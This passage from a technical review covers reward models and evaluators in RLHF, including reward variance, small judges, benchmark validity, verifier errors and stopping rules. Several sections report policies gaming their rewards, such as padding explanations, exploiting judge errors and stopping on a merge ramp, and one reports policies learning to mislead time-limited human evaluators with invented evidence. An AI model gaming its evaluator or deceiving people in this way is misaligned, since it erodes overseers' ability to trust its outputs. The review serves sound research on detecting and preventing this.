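Training with B increases the policy's preference for the fair answer about 100 times as fast as training with A. After one step of size 1, the odds of a fair answer over a poor one rise by 61% with B and 0.5% with A. With unlimited training, A would still produce the better policy, because B gives its highest score to the fair answer.

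Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, proved general results of this kind. They measure the spread of scores by the reward variance, which is half the average squared difference between the scores of two responses $y$ and $y'$ that the policy writes independently:

$$\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)]=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\pi}\big[(r(x,y)-r(x,y'))^2\big]$$

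Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, while reward variance depends on how far apart they are. In the example, the variance is 0.000026 for A and 0.24 for B.

Their main theorem concerns the time that training needs to raise the average reward on a prompt by a fixed amount. This time is at least proportional to

$$\Big(\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi_0}[r(x,y)]\Big)^{-1/3}$$

where $\pi_0$ is the starting policy and the average runs over the training prompts. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore makes the minimum time ten times as long. The bound applies to the gold reward as well as the proxy reward. A low variance makes the gradient small, and the proof shows that it also keeps the gradient from growing quickly.

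The theorem covers any language model that produces its next-token probabilities with a softmax, but it assumes exact gradients and extremely small steps. The bound also depends on the maximum response length, the KL coefficient and how strongly the model's weights affect its logits. If that last factor grew a lot during training, it could offset a low variance. The theorem gives only a minimum time, so a high variance doesn't guarantee fast progress.

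A second theorem covers simpler policies that have a separate logit for every possible response. For any such starting policy, there is a perfectly accurate reward model with which training takes arbitrarily long to improve the gold reward, and an almost completely inaccurate one with which training improves it quickly. The accurate reward model's scores all fall within a narrow range. The inaccurate one gives a single good response a high score and ranks all the others backward, so with 1,000 possible responses, it ranks at most 0.2% of pairs correctly. These are artificial extremes, and Razin and colleagues stress that accurate reward models are not inherently bad at training policies. They also prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-n, where only the order of the scores matters.

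### The same reward model with different policies

Reward variance depends on the policy as well as the reward model. If a reward model gives the excellent answer a 1 and the other two a 0, the gradient on the excellent answer's logit is 0.01 × 0.99, or about 0.01, for the policy above. For a policy that already writes that answer half the time, it is 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25.

A third theorem shows that the reward model that trains one policy faster can train another more slowly. In the theorem, two reward models each reward a different good response. Each model improves a policy quickly if the policy often writes the response that model rewards, and arbitrarily slowly if the policy almost never does, even if all the policies start out equally good.

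Policy size could matter for this reason, though it doesn't appear in the theorems. A reward model that easily separates a small policy's good and bad responses may give a large policy's responses almost equal scores if nearly all of them are good.

Razin and colleagues also trained several Pythia and Llama 3.2 policies with four public reward models, and the best reward model depended on the policy. On RewardBench, a standard accuracy benchmark, the 8B reward model scored 74.5, while a 3B one scored 90.9 and a 2B one scored 88.4. The least accurate of the four, another 2B model, had the highest reward variance for every policy. Policies trained with it gained the most on its own scores, but this didn't lead to a higher gold reward.

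### Six reward models for one policy

Another experiment kept the size of the reward models fixed. It used five reward models trained from the same 2.8B model as the policy, with a public reward model, ArmoRM, as the gold standard. The five differed in how many of their training prompts came with pairs of the policy's own responses rather than responses from the UltraFeedback dataset. A sixth reward model was ArmoRM itself with its scores divided by 1,000 on half of the prompts, which left every ranking correct but removed nearly all of the spread in scores on those prompts.

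| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of prompts with the policy's responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Gold reward, shrunk on half the prompts | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| Gold reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The team rescaled each reward model's scores to a total variance of 1 across all prompts, so a reward variance of 0.63 means that 63% of the variance is between responses to the same prompt. The rest is variance between prompts, which doesn't help the policy choose between responses.

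The shrunken gold reward improved the policy much more slowly than the less accurate reward models did. In the first couple of epochs, training on a proxy beat training on the gold reward itself. With longer training, the policy's gold reward score leveled off sooner when it was trained on a proxy, and sometimes fell. Reward models with high accuracy on UltraFeedback but low accuracy on the policy's own responses did poorly and tended to cause reward hacking.

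Policies trained with more accurate reward models usually reached a given gold reward at a smaller KL distance. This helps reconcile these results with the overoptimization curves of Gao and colleagues, which plot gold reward against KL distance and so don't show how many steps the policy took.

Across the six reward models, the gain in gold reward after one epoch had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's responses. The correlation with accuracy was negative partly because one of the six models was deliberately built to be perfectly accurate but uninformative. The average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. In three repeats with a 1B policy, however, the correlation was only 0.26 to 0.41 for variance alone and 0.29 to 0.89 for the average.

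### What GRPO's normalization repairs

GRPO divides by the standard deviation of each group's scores, which removes differences of scale. In the three-answer example, this changes the push on the fair answer to 0.45 under A and 0.48 under B, so the accurate reward model loses almost all of its disadvantage. A also now pushes the excellent answer three times as hard as B does.

The same division would undo the thousandfold shrinking of the gold reward. Razin and colleagues ran that test with RLOO, which subtracts the other responses' average score but does not divide by the spread, so the result may not carry over to GRPO. Multiplying every score by a constant did not help in their preliminary experiments, and it also amplifies noise.

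Normalization can't create a learning signal from a group whose scores are all tied. Such ties are rare when a reward model gives continuous scores but common when a judge only passes or fails each response.

Scores that crowd together near the maximum are also a problem. If four responses score 0.9985, 0.9995, 1 and 1, GRPO gives them advantages of −1.63, 0, 0.82 and 0.82, the same as for scores of 0.6, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.9. A gap of 0.001 therefore gets as much weight as a gap of 0.2, even if the smaller gap is just an error in the reward model.

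### A 1.7B judge against 8B judges

In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested judges that check a response against a list of criteria. The reward is the weighted share of criteria that the response meets. They compared two ways of getting a verdict from a Qwen3 model. A generative judge writes out whether the response meets a criterion. A probe is a small linear classifier that reads the model's internal activations and outputs the probability that the response meets the criterion. They trained the classifiers on GPT-4o's verdicts and left the language models unchanged.

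They then trained the same 4B policy on science questions with GRPO, changing only the judge. GPT-4o graded each trained policy on 100 held-out questions. The untrained policy scored 0.232. The table also gives each judge's agreement with GPT-4o on a fixed set of responses, measured by macro-F1 (maximum 1).

| Judge | Agreement with GPT-4o | Trained policy's score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
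| 0.6B probe | 0.793 | 0.562 | 0.490–0.631 |
| 1.7B probe | 0.835 | 0.643 | 0.573–0.708 |
| 4B probe | 0.851 | 0.588 | 0.514–0.659 |
| 8B probe | 0.864 | 0.506 | 0.432–0.575 |
| 8B generative | 0.609 | 0.594 | 0.523–0.662 |

The 1.7B probe agreed with GPT-4o far more often than the 8B generative judge did, so a larger judge wasn't always more accurate. Among the probes, agreement rose steadily with size, but the trained policy got worse when the probe was larger than 1.7B. Judging took 2.3 hours with the 1.7B probe and 25 hours with the 8B generative judge.

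Xie and colleagues suggest that the larger probes' scores were too close to the maximum. At step 800, they examined eight groups of four responses from each of three runs. The 8B probe scored every response above 0.95, with an average standard deviation of 0.0005 within a group. The 1.7B probe's average standard deviation was 0.032, and it scored every response above 0.95 in only one of its eight groups.

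This evidence is weak, since the team ran each judge only once, and the causation could run the other way. The team measured spread late in training, after each policy had adapted to its own judge. By then, the 8B probe's policy may have learned to write responses that the probe scores near 1 regardless of quality. GPT-4o gave a zero to one of that policy's responses, which was full of repeated stray formatting. Spread also doesn't explain the whole ranking. The 8B generative judge had the widest spread of the three, at 0.102, but its policy scored lower than the 1.7B probe's. The intervals for those two policies overlap, so the gap between the policies trained with the 1.7B and 8B probes is more convincing.

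### Errors that help and errors that harm

Two reward models with the same accuracy and spread can still have very different effects, depending on which responses they get wrong. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) sorts errors by their effect on training, using the same logit formula as the example above.

Reward model errors are harmful when they give high scores to bad responses. If the policy writes a bad response often, such a score can slow training even when it is lower than the best response's score. An error does little harm if the response still scores below the policy's current average, because training then usually makes that response rarer. Errors on responses that the policy almost never writes also have little effect.

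Underrating a mediocre response can also help. Suppose that the true values of the poor, fair and excellent answers are 0, 0.8 and 1. Training on these values raises the fair answer's logit by 0.186 and the excellent answer's by only 0.007, because the policy already writes the fair answer much more often. The policy can then write mostly fair answers for a long time before it shifts to excellent ones. A reward model that wrongly scores the fair answer 0 lowers that answer's logit slightly and raises the excellent answer's by 0.010. Shang and colleagues proved that the time saved can be arbitrarily large when the best response starts out rare enough. The proof assumes a single prompt, exact gradients and responses that share no features. When a mediocre response resembles the best one, training toward it may not slow progress toward the best one.

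They saw a similar effect when they trained a 1.7B language model policy with GRPO to follow two formatting rules at once. When one rule was much easier for the starting policy, giving half a point for each rule sometimes taught it only the easier one, while giving a reward only when it followed both rules taught it both. In other cases, partial credit worked well.

To test whether these ideas help in choosing a reward model, the team trained four policies of 1B to 3B parameters with each of 13 reward models. They adjusted the accuracy measure so that a wrong ranking doesn't count if every rejected response scores below the policy's average. The adjusted measure usually predicted the gain in gold reward better than plain accuracy, but its correlation with that gain was below 0.4 and was negative in some settings. Giving more weight to responses the policy was likely to write did not consistently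 help.

### Reward models on the policy's own responses

In *It Takes Two*, Lu, Shen and colleagues (2024) varied the quality of the policy and the reward model without changing their size. They trained ten policies and ten reward models from LLaMA2-7B on different amounts of data from the question-and-answer site StackExchange, then ran RLHF with every pairing. Improving either model generally improved the results up to a point, then stopped helping.

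The reward models did well on held-out comparisons from the dataset. But when Lu and colleagues showed people pairs of responses from two of the policies, the best reward model's rankings differed from theirs on 35% to 40% of the pairs. Some of this is ordinary disagreement between people, since InstructGPT's labelers disagreed with each other 27% of the time. Still, removing the prompts that caused the mismatches significantly improved RLHF. They also report that scaling up the models did not remove the mismatch.

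### Resistance to specific tricks

Average accuracy can also hide a weakness that a policy could exploit. *HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) presents RewardHackBench, a benchmark that pairs each good response with one that contains a deliberate flaw, such as a fake legal authority or a missing caveat. In the professional portion, which covers law, policy and compliance, the two responses are nearly the same length. The table shows how often eight public reward models preferred the good response on 967 test pairs.

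| Reward model | Size | Good response preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3 | 0.6B | 67.5% |
| InternLM2-reward | 1.8B | 70.0% |
| GRM-Llama-3.2 | 3B | 74.2% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.2 | 3B | 82.8% |
| RM-Mistral | 7B | 71.0% |
| FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM | 8B | 71.8% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1 | 8B | 84.1% |
| InternLM2-reward | 20B | 79.9% |

The 20B version of InternLM2 scored 10 points higher than the 1.8B version, but lower than a 3B and an 8B model. Two 8B models differed by more, 12 points. On one kind of fake authority, the 20B version of InternLM2 preferred the good response only 79% of the time, compared with 96% for the 1.8B version. The benchmark doesn't involve training a policy, so it identifies weaknesses without showing whether a policy would learn to exploit them.

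### How well benchmarks predict the trained policy

The most direct way to validate a benchmark is to train policies with many reward models and check whether the benchmark ranks the reward models in the same order as the policies they produce. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) did this for 12 measures in 12 domains, with people on a public platform comparing the trained policies. *RewardBench 2* (2025) trained 17 reward models and used them for RLHF. Their scores on five evaluations had correlations of 0.89 to 0.98 with one another, so the evaluations largely measure the same thing. But a high score did not ensure good results with PPO, especially when the reward model's training prompts differed from the policy's.

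Four other studies report correlations with the final result. *ToolRM* (2025) tests reward models for tool use with best-of-n, which doesn't train the policy. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) trains an 8B policy with 17 reward models and compares a general multilingual benchmark, M-RewardBench, with its own cultural benchmark, CARE. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) covers individual users' preferences. *R-Align* (2026) evaluates generative reward models on accuracy and on a stricter score that also checks the reasoning behind each verdict.

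| Study | Predictor | Method | Correlation with the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *ToolRM* | its own benchmark | best of 32 | 0.84 on average |
| *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness* | M-RewardBench | GRPO | weaker than 0.32 |
| *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness* | CARE | GRPO | above 0.77 |
| *Personalized RewardBench* | two existing datasets | PPO | 0.03 and 0.14 |
| *Personalized RewardBench* | its own benchmark | PPO | 0.37 |
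| *R-Align* | accuracy of verdicts | RLHF | 0.22 to 0.38 |
| *R-Align* | verdicts and reasoning, on HelpSteer3 | RLHF | 0.95 |

Benchmarks seem to predict best when they match the task or when the reward model only selects among finished responses. The general benchmarks predicted the results of training poorly, and Wang and colleagues found in the Nemotron-Cascade experiments that a higher RewardBench score did not always mean a better policy. The figures aren't strictly comparable because they mix different kinds of correlation. In the three studies that compared a team's own measure with others, the team's own did best. The low correlation for accuracy in *R-Align* may also have a simpler cause. All of the reward models scored between 73% and 76% on HelpSteer3, which leaves little variation to correlate with anything.

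### What to measure instead of size

A developer choosing between reward models can start by sampling responses from the initial policy on the training prompts. Razin and colleagues sampled ten responses for each of 500 prompts, which takes little compute compared with a training run. People or a trusted judge then label the better response in some of the pairs, and the developer can use these labels to measure each reward model's accuracy on the responses it will score.

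The same sample shows how much the scores vary within each prompt, and how many prompts have tied scores or scores crowded near the maximum. With GRPO, ties and crowding matter more than the overall scale of the scores. The labelers should focus on responses that score above the average for their prompt, because training makes those more common. If many of these responses are bad, the reward model is a poor choice even if its average accuracy is high.

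None of these measurements is reliable enough to settle the choice. A better test is to train a policy briefly with each leading candidate and compare the gold reward at equal numbers of steps and at equal KL distances. The reward model that looks best after a few hundred steps may still be the first to be overoptimized, so the checks need repeating as the policy changes. Parameter count is still useful for estimating cost and deciding which models from one family to try first.

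## What happens when a weak evaluator trains a stronger policy

A common worry about RLHF is that training will fail in predictable ways once the policy becomes more capable than its evaluator. This combines three claims that need separate tests: stronger policies exploit a fixed evaluator more, they start doing so earlier in training, and developers can know in advance what forms the exploitation will take. The evidence is mixed on the first claim, thin on the second and fairly good on the third. The evaluators in these experiments are weak in the sense that they make many mistakes, but few of the experiments establish that the policy is more capable than the evaluator.

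### Larger agents in simulated tasks

The best-known evidence on how much policies exploit flawed rewards comes from *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* by Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022). They trained agents to control traffic, set epidemic restrictions, dose insulin and play an Atari game. They wrote nine reward formulas that each omitted or misrepresented part of the real goal, and varied the agents' parameter counts by a factor of 100 or more. The agents were small neural networks, not language models, and each had a value model the same size as its policy.

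In one traffic task, the agent controls a car that must merge onto a busy highway. The real goal is a short average commute, but the agent is rewarded for a high average speed. Smaller agents merged and slowed the other traffic slightly, while larger ones stopped on the ramp and never merged. In a made-up example, ten cars might all travel at 20 meters per second after a merge. If one car stays stopped on the ramp instead, the other nine might travel at 25, which raises the average across all ten to 22.5.

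True reward fell as agents grew in five of the nine cases. In four of those, it fell suddenly at a size where the agents switched to a different strategy. It did not fall in the other four cases, and in one version of the Atari game larger agents earned more proxy reward and more true reward. Hacking occurred even when proxy and true reward were positively correlated.

The flaws in these formulas were not judging errors that a larger evaluator could have avoided. One epidemic reward, for example, counted health and the economy but left out the political damage from restrictions, and larger agents imposed restrictions before the public could see a reason for them. More capable agents can clearly do more harm when their goal is incomplete. But the sudden shifts appeared between agents of different sizes, so they don't show that larger agents start hacking earlier in training.

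### Three policy sizes and one inaccurate judge

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei et al., 2026) trained Qwen2.5 policies of 7B, 14B and 32B to answer medical questions. GPT-4o-mini checked each response against a list of weighted criteria, and the weighted share it marked as met was the reward for GRPO training. A panel of three much stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) also graded responses from these policies but did not affect training. On the untrained 7B policy's responses, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of the medical criteria and wrongly marked another 10% as met.

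The team compared checkpoints 25 steps apart and measured how many of the new credits were wrong:

$$\text{exploitation rate}=\frac{\sum w\,N\,J}{\sum w\,N}$$

Here $w$ is a criterion's weight, $N$ is 1 if GPT-4o-mini credits the criterion after not crediting it at the previous checkpoint, and $J$ is 1 if all three panel models reject it. For the 7B policy, the rate rose from 39% to 65%. The 14B and 32B policies also started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points. When the 7B policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B, which agreed with the panel 92% of the time, the rate stayed between 15% and 21%.

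The exploitation rate can rise even when the judge makes no more errors than before. Suppose the judge wrongly credits 6 criteria in every interval. If the policy also satisfies 40 new criteria early in training, 13% of the new credits are wrong. Later, when few easy criteria remain and the policy satisfies only 3 new ones, 67% are wrong. But a shortage of easy criteria can't explain why the 7B policy's panel score peaked and then fell. Its score on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450.

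By another measure, the larger policies exploited the judge less. All three policies ended with similar scores from GPT-4o-mini, but the larger ones scored higher with the trusted panel, so the gap between the two scores was smaller. Mahmoud and colleagues trained each policy only once. OpenAI has not published GPT-4o-mini's size, and the model may well be more capable than the 7B policy it trained.

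### Larger policies that hacked less

A third study found a clear decline with size. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen3-VL policies, which read images as well as text, to answer harmless questions and refuse risky ones. The simplest reward checked only the form of the response and favored refusals. A second reward also looked for keywords from a reference answer, and a third added a keyword check for evidence from the image. A 235B model then judged which of the trained policies' responses showed reward hacking.

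| Policy | Form only | Form and answer keywords | Form, answer and image keywords |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 42.6% | 25.5% | 27.7% |
| 4B | 33.2% | 16.6% | 20.0% |
| 8B | 19.1% | 14.5% | 17.2% |
| 32B | 18.3% | 11.9% | 14.1% |

Reward hacking fell as the policy grew under every reward, but with the form-only reward it hardly fell after 8B. In 55% of comparisons, the 32B policy trained on that reward gave a worse response than it had before reinforcement learning. This is partly because a large policy probably starts from better responses, which are harder to match.

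The team also ran a stress test in which the reward was +5 for one fixed refusal and −1 for anything else, so no honest answer could earn a good score. Policy size barely affected the rate of hacking under two of the three algorithms. At every size from 2B to 8B, policies trained with RLOO hacked in 67% to 68% of responses, and those trained with GRPO in 48% to 53%. With DAPO, a variant of GRPO, the rate fell from 67% at 2B to 46% at 8B.

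### Why the results differ

The studies disagree partly because they measure different things. Pan and colleagues measured true reward, Mahmoud and colleagues measured the share of new credits that were wrong, and Yao and colleagues measured the share of all responses that a strong judge classified as hacking. A larger policy can improve on the real task and still get the same share of its new credits by mistake, as the three rubric-trained policies did.

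The rewards also differ in how highly they score the intended behavior. In the merging task, getting the highest proxy score requires giving up on the real goal, and only the larger agents found the strategy that achieves that score. In the medical and image tasks, a correct response usually scores well too. A larger policy can produce more correct responses, so exploiting the evaluator's errors raises its score less.

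Task difficulty probably matters for the same reason. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested five current models in text games with built-in loopholes, and most of them hacked steadily more as the games got harder. A larger model finds a fixed set of tasks easier, so it may hack less on them but more when developers give it harder work. In *SpecBench* (2026), a test of coding agents, strong and weak models both passed nearly all of the visible tests. The weaker ones did much worse on hidden tests, and even the strongest had some gap between their visible and hidden scores. The benchmark tested finished models and did not train any of them against the tests.

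In comparisons of finished models, an effect of training can also look like an effect of size. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a review of evaluation failures, draws no general conclusion about scale from differences in hacking rates between models. It cites a benchmark on which DeepSeek-V3 exploited loopholes in 0.6% of cases. R1-Zero, a version of the same model with the same number of parameters but further reinforcement learning, did so in 13.9%.

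Stronger policies seem likely to exploit an evaluator more than weaker ones do when the exploit takes skill and earns a higher reward than doing the task as intended. They may exploit it less when they can get the same reward by doing the task as intended.

### Timing

There is little evidence that stronger policies hack the reward sooner. In the rubric study, panel scores were highest at step 250 for the 7B policy, step 200 for the 14B and step 400 for the 32B. The 32B run ended at step 400, so its score may still have been rising. In the story-writing experiments, an 8B policy peaked well before a 4B one under one kind of judge, but in OpenAI's synthetic experiments, two policy sizes peaked at almost the same KL distance.

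The starting policy's habits may matter more than its size. If a share $q$ of the responses that the verifier accepts are hacks, then

$$\text{correct responses}=\text{accepted responses}\times(1-q)$$

Suppose that acceptance rises from 40% to 60% of responses, and let $q$ be the share of accepted responses that are hacks. If $q$ rises from 50% to 70%, correct responses fall from 20% to 18% of the total. If $q$ rises only from 10% to 20%, correct responses increase from 36% to 48%. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), which studied automatic checkers that make errors, correctness fell throughout training when the hack share started at 0.5 and rose throughout when it started at 0.1. In a third case, correctness rose at first and fell later. A larger starting policy could have a higher or lower hack share, so its size alone doesn't determine when the decline begins.

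### Which errors a policy exploits

The clearest evidence on how a policy exploits a weak evaluator comes from *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026), which used a task with exact answers. Rules allowed or blocked a software agent's action depending on ten features, such as the tool and the user's role, and a 4B policy had to explain each decision by naming the features responsible. There are only 124,416 combinations of feature values, so a program can work out exactly which features mattered. The true reward combines precision, the share of cited features that mattered, with recall, the share of necessary features that the policy cited.

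The team then degraded this exact verifier in several ways and trained a policy against each version. Before training, they measured each verifier's selection error, which is the chance that it prefers the worse of two explanations, counting a tie as half an error. The policy started with a true reward of 0.731. Where the table gives two results, they come from two runs.

| What the training verifier rewards | Selection error | True reward after training |
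|---|---|---|
| Exact true reward | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Citing enough features to fix the decision | 0.208 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Recall only | 0.132 | 0.692 |
| Stating the right decision | 0.504 | 0.714 |
| True reward with 5% random errors per feature | 0.043 | 0.821 |
| The same with 15% errors | 0.143 | 0.678, 0.648 |
| The same with 30% errors | 0.308 | 0.641 |

When the verifier accepted bad explanations, the policy padded them with extra features. Suppose that three features matter and the policy cites eight, including those three. Recall is 1, but precision is 0.375, and the true reward, before any penalties, is 0.55. A verifier that ignores precision gives this explanation the maximum score. A perfect explanation would score the same, but padding is safer when the policy can't reliably identify which features matter. In one of these runs, the average number of cited features rose from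 5.1 to 8.6.

A verifier that overrates a response does little harm if the policy almost never writes it. If the policy writes it occasionally, training makes it more common, and the error then affects more samples. When the verifier wrongly rejects a good response, training makes that response rarer, so the mistake happens less often, but the policy loses good behavior.

False rejections can also stop learning. Suppose a policy solves a problem 10% of the time and GRPO samples eight responses. With a perfect verifier, at least one response earns a reward in 57% of groups. If the verifier rejects four out of five correct responses, this falls to 15%. The other groups provide no learning signal because all their scores are zero. Accepting every response has the same effect because the scores are again tied. The verifier that checked only the decision gave nearly every response full marks,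 and 137 of 150 training steps produced no learning signal.

Random errors had a different effect in a GSM8K experiment cited by Arunkumar and colleagues, where false rejections did more harm than false acceptances. The two findings are compatible if false acceptances are dangerous mainly when the policy can exploit many of them with one habit. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) tested this by having a verifier accept certain wrong answers. With the overall rate of false acceptance held constant, hacking increased with the number of prompts that shared the same accepted wrong answer. Hacking disappeared when each prompt had its own copy of the model, so that learning on one prompt could not affect another.

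In the rubric study, GPT-5.4 described each of 53,447 cases where the judge wrongly gave credit, and the team sorted the descriptions into three groups. The judge accepted responses that met only part of a criterion (36%), inferred content that the response never stated (35%), or accepted a loosely related point (29%). These proportions barely changed during training, and they were nearly the same for GPT-OSS-120B, which made about a seventh as many errors as GPT-4o-mini. A developer could therefore have learned the likely mix of errors by checking the judge on the starting policy's responses.

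Training can also go wrong when the judge applies the rubric correctly but the rubric itself is bad. About 90% of the weight in these rubrics rewarded responses for including something, and only 9% depended on avoiding errors or other faults. After training with the stronger judge, the panel of three models preferred the trained medical policy to the original on 86% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78% when it did not. Responses had become more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. This is predictable when a rubric gives so little weight to faults, and a better judge would not fix it because it would still be applying the same rubric.

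Other evaluators have weaknesses that a test can find before training. Liu and colleagues found that one 3B reward model preferred the good response only 21% of the time when the flawed one left out expressions of uncertainty. Even so, developers who know the kind of weakness may still not be able to predict exactly what behavior the policy will learn. They might have guessed that small judges would reward superficial qualities in stories, but probably not that nearly every story would open with the same line.

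Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, sort reward hacking by what the policy exploits: surface features such as length, shortcuts in reasoning, the evaluator's biases, and the environment that records the results. They expect policies to move through these levels as they become more capable. The categories are useful for planning tests, but the experiments above mostly involve the first two, so those experiments provide little evidence that policies progress this way.

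### People as the weak evaluator

People can be weak evaluators even of a small model if they have too little time. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained 7B policies with PPO to write programs and to answer questions about long passages. For each question, the policy chose one of two answers and argued for it. Thirty-five evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer, although the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which most people would need about 15 minutes to read. Ten students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests.

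| Task and training reward | Change in human approval (points) | Wrong outputs accepted before RLHF | Wrong outputs accepted after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model for this task | +6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | +14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three settings. The trained policies gave more convincing invented evidence and more consistent arguments for wrong answers. Their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed the evaluators' tests. The evaluators had not supplied the training rewards, so the policies had learned habits that earned high rewards and also convinced people. Policies trained on actual correctness misled people far less often.

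Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later found serious problems with the question-answering experiments. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, they report that the training code cut the passages so short that 86% to 88% of the examples lacked the information needed to answer. The reward model did not receive the passage, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it against the text. In their rerun of the original setup, the policies answered with the same letter about 98% of the time.

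They then corrected the setting that used the general reward model. With full passages, a newer Llama model and a prompt that asked for reasoning first, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the hacking disappeared. When they shortened the passages again and kept the other changes, the policy learned little but still didn't hack. The missing text explains most of the failure to learn, but the original hacking must also have depended on the older model or some other part of the setup.

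The critique greatly weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead people. It does not overturn the human results for these policies, and Chandna and colleagues neither repeated the human study nor retrained the programming policy. Programming prompts were also cut short, but only about a third of them. Neither study varied the policy's size, so whether a stronger policy would mislead people more remains untested. A larger reward model would not have solved the main problem, because it too would have judged the arguments without the passage.

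### How a better policy can spoil an audit

*Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits* (Cieślak and Łubiński, 2026) shows that one natural way for a developer to check during training whether the evaluator still works gets worse because the policy improves.

Their example from GSM8K uses a verifier that checks only the format of an answer. A successful response needs the right format and the right number. The audit measures how often the verifier scores a random success above a random failure, with ties counting as half, a measure known as AUC. A perfect format checker always ranks a success above a response with the wrong format, but it ties when a failure has the right format and the wrong number. If a share $q$ of failures have the right format, then

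$$\text{AUC}=(1-q)\times 1+q\times\tfrac12=1-\tfrac{q}{2}$$

As the policy's success rate rose from 30% to 65%, the format checker's score fell from 0.92 to 0.51. The checker still recognized bad formatting almost perfectly, but the policy hardly produced any. Before training, 16% of failures had the right format, so a perfect format checker would have scored 0.92 at telling successes from failures. After training, 96% did, so it would have scored 0.52, barely better than chance.

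Replacing or retraining the verifier because of that low score can make it worse. Fresh samples contain few format errors to learn from, and labels for overall success train the verifier to predict something other than format. In experiments on heart recordings, this kind of retraining made the verifier less accurate on responses from other sources and let more constraint violations through. Developers can avoid this by labeling the component directly and keeping old failures in both the audit and the retraining data. The problem doesn't arise if they already audit the verifier this way.

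### Early warning signs

Training reward gives almost no warning that a policy is getting worse. In the rubric study, it was highest at or near the last checkpoint of every run, including runs whose panel scores had already fallen. In the path-search experiments, the judge that gave the highest training rewards produced the worst system. Stopping when the loss levels off is not much better. *EvalStop* (2026), which schedules RLHF jobs on shared hardware, found that this rule caught only 38% of hacking runs and also stopped 25% of healthy ones. A rule that used scores from a separate evaluation was right 98% of the time when it stopped a run, and it stopped only 1.5% of healthy runs.

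Mahmoud and colleagues propose a stopping rule that needs no outside judge. They put the rubric $C$ in the policy's prompt, sample responses, and measure how much less likely the policy would be to write them without the rubric:

$$\Delta=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x,C)}\left[\frac{\log\pi(y\mid x)-\log\pi(y\mid x,C)}{|y|}\right]$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens. This self-internalization gap is usually negative. It approaches zero as the policy learns to answer as it would if it could see the rubric. The rule keeps the checkpoint where the gap is closest to zero.

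With the weak judge, the rule selected the checkpoint with the best panel score for the 7B and 14B policies, and a checkpoint 75 steps before the best one for the 32B policy. The selected checkpoints scored at most 0.13% below the best panel score, compared with 0.45% to 1.81% below for checkpoints selected by training reward. This improvement is small, but the HealthBench results suggest that late checkpoints can be worse than their panel scores indicate.

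The rule works only if the policy already writes good responses when it can see the rubric, as these policies did from the start. It also can't detect a bad rubric. With the stronger judge, the gap kept improving to the end of training, even though judges without the rubric preferred the original policy. A peak is visible only in hindsight, so the developer has to save checkpoints and keep training past the peak for a while.

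Methods that look for unusual behavior have done worse. Pan and colleagues compared each agent's actions with those of a smaller, trusted agent. Their three detectors separated bad policies from acceptable ones well on some tasks, with AUCs of up to 0.89 (0.5 is chance), but each scored below 0.6 on at least one task. Wen and colleagues tried a classifier that reads a model's internal activations. It was nearly perfect at detecting flaws that other researchers had deliberately trained into a model, but little better than chance on Wen and colleagues' own misleading policy.

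Some hopeful results come from looking inside the model. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) found that hidden states differed between overoptimized and normal responses, though its case study shows only eight of each. In one coding environment, *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) found visible hacking only in models that had a measurable ability to predict the evaluator's verdict. Both appeared above a certain model size. But safety training could partly suppress the hacking without removing the ability, so the ability shows only that a model could hack.

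### What developers can predict before training

A test of the evaluator on deliberately good and bad responses can show which errors it makes and whether it tends to accept too much or too little. A short trial run shows how often its scores leave the policy nothing to learn from. Arunkumar and colleagues combined these measurements into an estimate of the damage, meaning how much true reward a run loses compared with training on the exact reward:

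$$\text{damage}\approx\beta\,s\,u$$

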